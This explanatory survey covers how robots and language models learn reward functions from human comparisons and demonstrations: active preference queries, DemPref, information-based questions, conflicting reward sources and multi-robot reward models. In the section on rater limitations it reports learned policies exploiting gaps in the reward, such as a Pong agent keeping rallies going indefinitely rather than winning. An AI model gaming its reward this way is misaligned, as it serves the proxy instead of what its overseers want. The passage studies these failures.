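Two papers from 2017 argued for asking people to compare behaviours because people can't demonstrate everything they want. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) gave the examples of moving a robot arm with many joints and performing an aggressive driving manoeuvre. People also find it hard to assign such motions a numerical reward. The paper's algorithm therefore builds pairs of trajectories from scratch and asks which is better. It chooses the pair whose answer should remove the most probability from the candidate rewards, a criterion called volume removal. In a driving simulation, it converged on the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't build them from scratch.

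That algorithm needs a designer to supply the reward's features. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did without them by training neural networks to predict the reward. They had in mind robots with many degrees of freedom and bodies very unlike a person's. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The robot practises, using reinforcement learning to maximise the reward the networks currently predict.
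2. The software picks pairs of clips from this practice, each one to two seconds long, and a person says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared.
3. The networks adjust their predicted rewards to fit all the answers so far.

The software trains several networks on different samples of the answers and asks people about the clips on which their predictions differ most. It also assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right answer is, so a single answer can change the odds between two rewards by at most a factor of 19 (0.95 divided by 0.05).

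A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 answers, which the researchers gave themselves in less than an hour. No person could easily have demonstrated the backflip, and it isn't clear how to write a reward for it. Hired raters gave most of the answers for eight standard simulated robot tasks. On these tasks, 700 answers were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning with the true reward, though each result with human answers comes from a single run.

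### A rough guess from demonstrations, refined by questions

Answering hundreds of comparisons is practical when a simulator produces the clips, but it is a lot to ask of someone standing next to a real robot arm. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, observed that a learner using only comparisons needs most of its questions to find the right region of possible rewards, after which it learns quickly and accurately. Even a clumsy demonstration can identify that region, so their method, DemPref, combines demonstrations with comparisons.

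It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with a weight vector w of length at most 1. Before any data, every such vector is equally likely. The person then gives one or more demonstrations, and the belief becomes

P(w | demonstrations) ∝ exp(βᴰ w·ΣΦ(ξ))

where ΣΦ(ξ) adds up the features of all the demonstrations and βᴰ is the learner's confidence in them. This formula leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann model, the sum over the choice set. That makes it easy to compute but very rough. In the coffee example, a demonstration of path B would leave the belief in w = 3 at 50%, because B spills nothing and so scores −2 whatever w is.

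In the second stage, DemPref builds two trajectories by volume removal, asks the person to choose one, updates the belief with the comparison formula and repeats. Optionally, it includes the demonstration as a third choice, so that at least one option is sensible, and asks the person to rank all three. The top-ranked trajectory then replaces the demonstration in the next question. In simulation, ranking three options (up to 2.6 bits per answer) worked as well as picking a favourite from five (up to 2.3 bits).

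Palan and colleagues tested the basic version on simulated people with known weights and measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones in direction. The table shows how many questions a learner with no demonstration needed to match a learner given one demonstration and ten questions.

| Task | Questions needed without a demonstration |
|---|---|
| Driving on a highway | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) | 35 |
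| Reaching with a Fetch robot arm | 20 |

On the reaching task, the learner improved more slowly with three demonstrations than with one, though it still did better than with none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of the demonstrations on that task, which made the learner more confident in a less accurate belief.

They then asked 15 people to train a real Fetch, a mobile robot with a seven-joint arm. The gripper had to get as close as possible to a goal while avoiding a block and staying low over the table. Each person used two systems, in varying order. One was Bayesian IRL with five demonstrations, which people gave by steering the gripper from a keyboard. The other was DemPref with one demonstration and 15 questions. Training with DemPref took a person about 30 minutes. Participants then watched the real robot follow each learned reward in a layout not used for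 training.

Significantly more people thought the DemPref robot did the task better, and significantly more would choose DemPref to train a robot for a similar task (p = 0.02 for both). They did not rate it as significantly easier to use (p = 0.30), even though many had struggled with the keyboard. The software took about 45 seconds to produce each question, or 11 minutes of waiting in total. One person also found it hard to tell what the options were meant to compare.

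The IRL robot often didn't try to reach the goal. In several cases it had learned too large a penalty for being near the block, and in one of the test layouts the block was closer than before. Reward ambiguity makes this kind of transfer failure possible, and Palan and colleagues expect that better features and more varied training layouts would have reduced it.

The researchers chose the numbers of demonstrations and questions so that a simulated person would do about equally well with both systems. The gap therefore probably comes from something real people do differently, most likely their poor control of the arm. A better interface than a keyboard might have narrowed it. Nobody trained the robot with questions alone, so the study doesn't show whether the demonstration was necessary. The researchers also set the goal, so the study provides little evidence about how well DemPref learns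 a person's own tastes.

### Which questions to ask, and when

Volume removal has a flaw that Bıyık and colleagues, who include Palan, found later. It favours questions for which the robot thinks every answer is equally likely. Showing the same trajectory twice meets this condition perfectly, and they prove that no question scores higher. They instead choose the question with the most expected information:

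information = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is how unsure a person with weights w would be, averaged over the robot's belief about w. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer easily but whose answer the robot can't predict. The table applies this to the coffee example, with β = 1 and both values of w equally likely.

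| Options shown | Second option chosen if w = 3 | If w = 0.5 | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A, path B | 88% | 38% | 0.95 bits | 0.74 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Path B, path B again | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Spill 4 units in 1 unit of time, spill nothing in 8 | 99% | 1% | 1 bit | 0.06 bits | 0.94 bits |

Volume removal gives the last two questions the same score. But if the person picks the dry option in the last one, the belief in w = 3 rises from 50% to 99%, while the question with the repeated path leaves it at 50%.

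In tests with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people with the real Fetch, participants found the questions chosen for information significantly easier (p < 0.005). The same calculation also determines when the robot stops asking. If a designer assigns each question a penalty, such as for the person's time, the robot stops once no question is expected to provide enough information to outweigh its penalty.

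Bıyık and colleagues also prove that collecting demonstrations before asking questions gives at least as much information as the reverse order. The person gives demonstrations without knowing what the robot is uncertain about, so their timing doesn't change how informative they are. Questions are more informative after the demonstrations because the robot can choose them to address whatever the demonstrations left unclear.

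The argument is complete for a single question but less secure for a series, because the robot picks each question without planning ahead, and a series chosen that way isn't always the best one. The simulations offer some reassurance, since over 100 runs on each of four tasks the learner did consistently but only slightly better with the demonstration first. Including a demonstration at all mattered more than when it came.

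The theorem also measures information using the robot's model of the demonstrator. If that model is wrong, early demonstrations can lead the robot to ask the wrong questions. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that too many imprecise demonstrations may harm the result, and leave open how many are best.

### When demonstrations and answers disagree

Suppose the person whose joystick can't hold a cup level has demonstrated path A three times, and the robot wrongly assumes they could have taken path B. The probability it assigns to w = 3 has fallen to 0.7%. The person now watches both paths and says that B is better. At β = 1, they would have to say so six times in a row before that probability rose above 50%.

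The usual defence against bad demonstrations is to give all demonstrations less weight, but the learner then gets very little from good ones too. In most of their tests, Bıyık and colleagues set the confidence parameter to 0.02 for demonstrations and in effect to 1 for comparisons. With those values, the three demonstrations lower the belief only to 48%, and a single answer then raises it to 68%.

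*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) considers conflicts like this more generally. For example, Alice tells her assistant she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. If one method infers with high confidence that she wants toast and another that she wants cake, at least one of them is wrong. Multiplying the two likelihoods, as Bayes' rule requires, then gives every reward a very low probability, and rescaling the result can produce nonsense.

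They propose that the robot instead become less certain, by treating both rewards as possible, along with others that favour behaviour in between. It can then avoid actions that would be hard to undo and ask for clarification. However, the more possibilities the robot keeps, the less guidance it has about what to do in the meantime. The method has also been tried only in a toy environment.

Some learners settle the conflict in advance by assuming that people always prefer a human's trajectory to the learner's own. According to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), Ibarz and colleagues built in this assumption in 2018, when they trained a game-playing program first on human demonstrations and then on comparisons. It reduces the number of labels needed while the program is still bad, but it recreates the joystick problem. If the robot finds the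 dry path by itself, the learner will still rank the demonstration that spilled the coffee higher.

### What raters miss

Comparing is easier than demonstrating, but it takes time. The raters hired by Christiano and colleagues answered in 3 to 5 seconds because the clips were short. If a real robot had to perform two 20-second motions for every question, the motions for 700 questions would take nearly 8 hours, not including the time raters spent answering.

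*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) adds questions about features to each comparison and reports that the robot learned faster and matched people's preferences better. A person who prefers path A could then say whether time was the reason. This would stop the robot from inferring that someone avoiding the meeting room is in a hurry, but the person could give the meeting room as the reason only if the robot already had a feature for it.

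Raters also make mistakes. On most of the Atari games that Christiano and colleagues tested, training on human answers worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, training on computer-generated answers based on the true score. In Q*bert, the program trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

Raters sometimes departed from the true reward in ways that helped. In the driving game Enduro, they tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, and the program trained on their judgements did better than the same kind of program trained on the real score. This resembles potential shaping. But the extra reward for progress may mislead a researcher who treats the learned reward as a description of what people value, or who uses it in a different environment.

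People who compare behaviours on video can judge only what the video shows. The standard versions of the simulated robot tasks penalise large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because torque isn't visible on video. On a real arm, a reward learned from video alone could therefore favour a motion that looks smooth but strains the motors. Touch is just as hard to see, and *TaRL*, a 2026 paper listed in the survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), learns rewards from tactile demonstrations instead.

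Raters also can't judge behaviour that the robot hasn't tried yet. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the start of training, the learned reward covered only part of the task. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept rallies going indefinitely. Collecting answers throughout training prevented this, because raters could mark down the endless rallies when they appeared. A robot trained this way needs someone available throughout its training.

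### Reward models trained on many robots

Most recent work on robots tries to avoid asking a person about every new task. Researchers train one large reward model on videos from many robots, give it a written instruction, and use it to score new attempts. According to *RoboReward* (2026), this would be useful because reinforcement learning on real robots had depended on people supplying rewards or writing reward functions by hand. Its model takes in a whole attempt and gives a single score from 1 to 5 for how far the robot got.

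Such a model has to be trained on failures, but robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so developers create failures artificially. *RoboReward* pairs a successful video with an instruction that it doesn't fulfil. ReWiND, as *Dream2Reward* (2026) explains, plays parts of a few demonstrations backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work.

*Robometer* adds comparisons to this approach. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues collected more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people, and included many failed attempts. They trained a vision-language model on two tasks together. Given a successful demonstration of T frames, it learns to estimate progress at frame t as t/T. Given a pair of videos, it learns to predict which better fulfils the instruction. Failed attempts have no progress labels, because it is unclear how much progress a robot has made if it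 drops a cup halfway through a task, but they can still be used as the worse video in a pair.

No person answered these comparisons. The researchers generated them by three rules:

- An expert demonstration beats a failed attempt at the same task.
- A video of the requested task beats a video of a different one.
- A demonstration played forwards beats the same one partly rewound.

On new scenes at three institutions, the model ranked attempts 14% better on average than earlier reward models. Robots that learned with its help succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those that learned with the best alternative. Its uses included reinforcement learning on a real robot and filtering bad demonstrations out of a dataset.

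These results are good evidence that one reward model can tell success from failure on many robots, but weaker evidence that it captures what a particular person wants. The first rule assumes that the demonstrator is an expert, and under the t/T labels a detour forced by a joystick counts as steady progress. If one robot carries the coffee over a laptop, another carries it around the laptop, and both succeed, none of the three rules determines which behaviour is better.

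Robots can also use learned rewards to improve on the demonstrations they started from. π\*0.6, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, first learns from demonstrations and then improves through reinforcement learning. A value function, trained to predict how far the robot is from completing the task, is used to identify which actions helped. As with LfCD-GRIP, the robot can find a faster way to the goal through practice. It can also learn from its errors during practice, which a policy that only copies demonstrations can't do in the same way.

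Developers of language models adopted a similar order. They typically train a model to copy answers that people have written, then show people several of the model's own answers and ask which is better. They fit a reward model to these comparisons and use it to guide further training, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People can type an answer more easily than they can steer a robot hand, but many can recognise a good proof or poem that they couldn't have written. Recent research also applies IRL to the demonstrations. In an arithmetic experiment by Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, the learner inferred a useful reward from imperfect demonstrators without anyone comparing answers.
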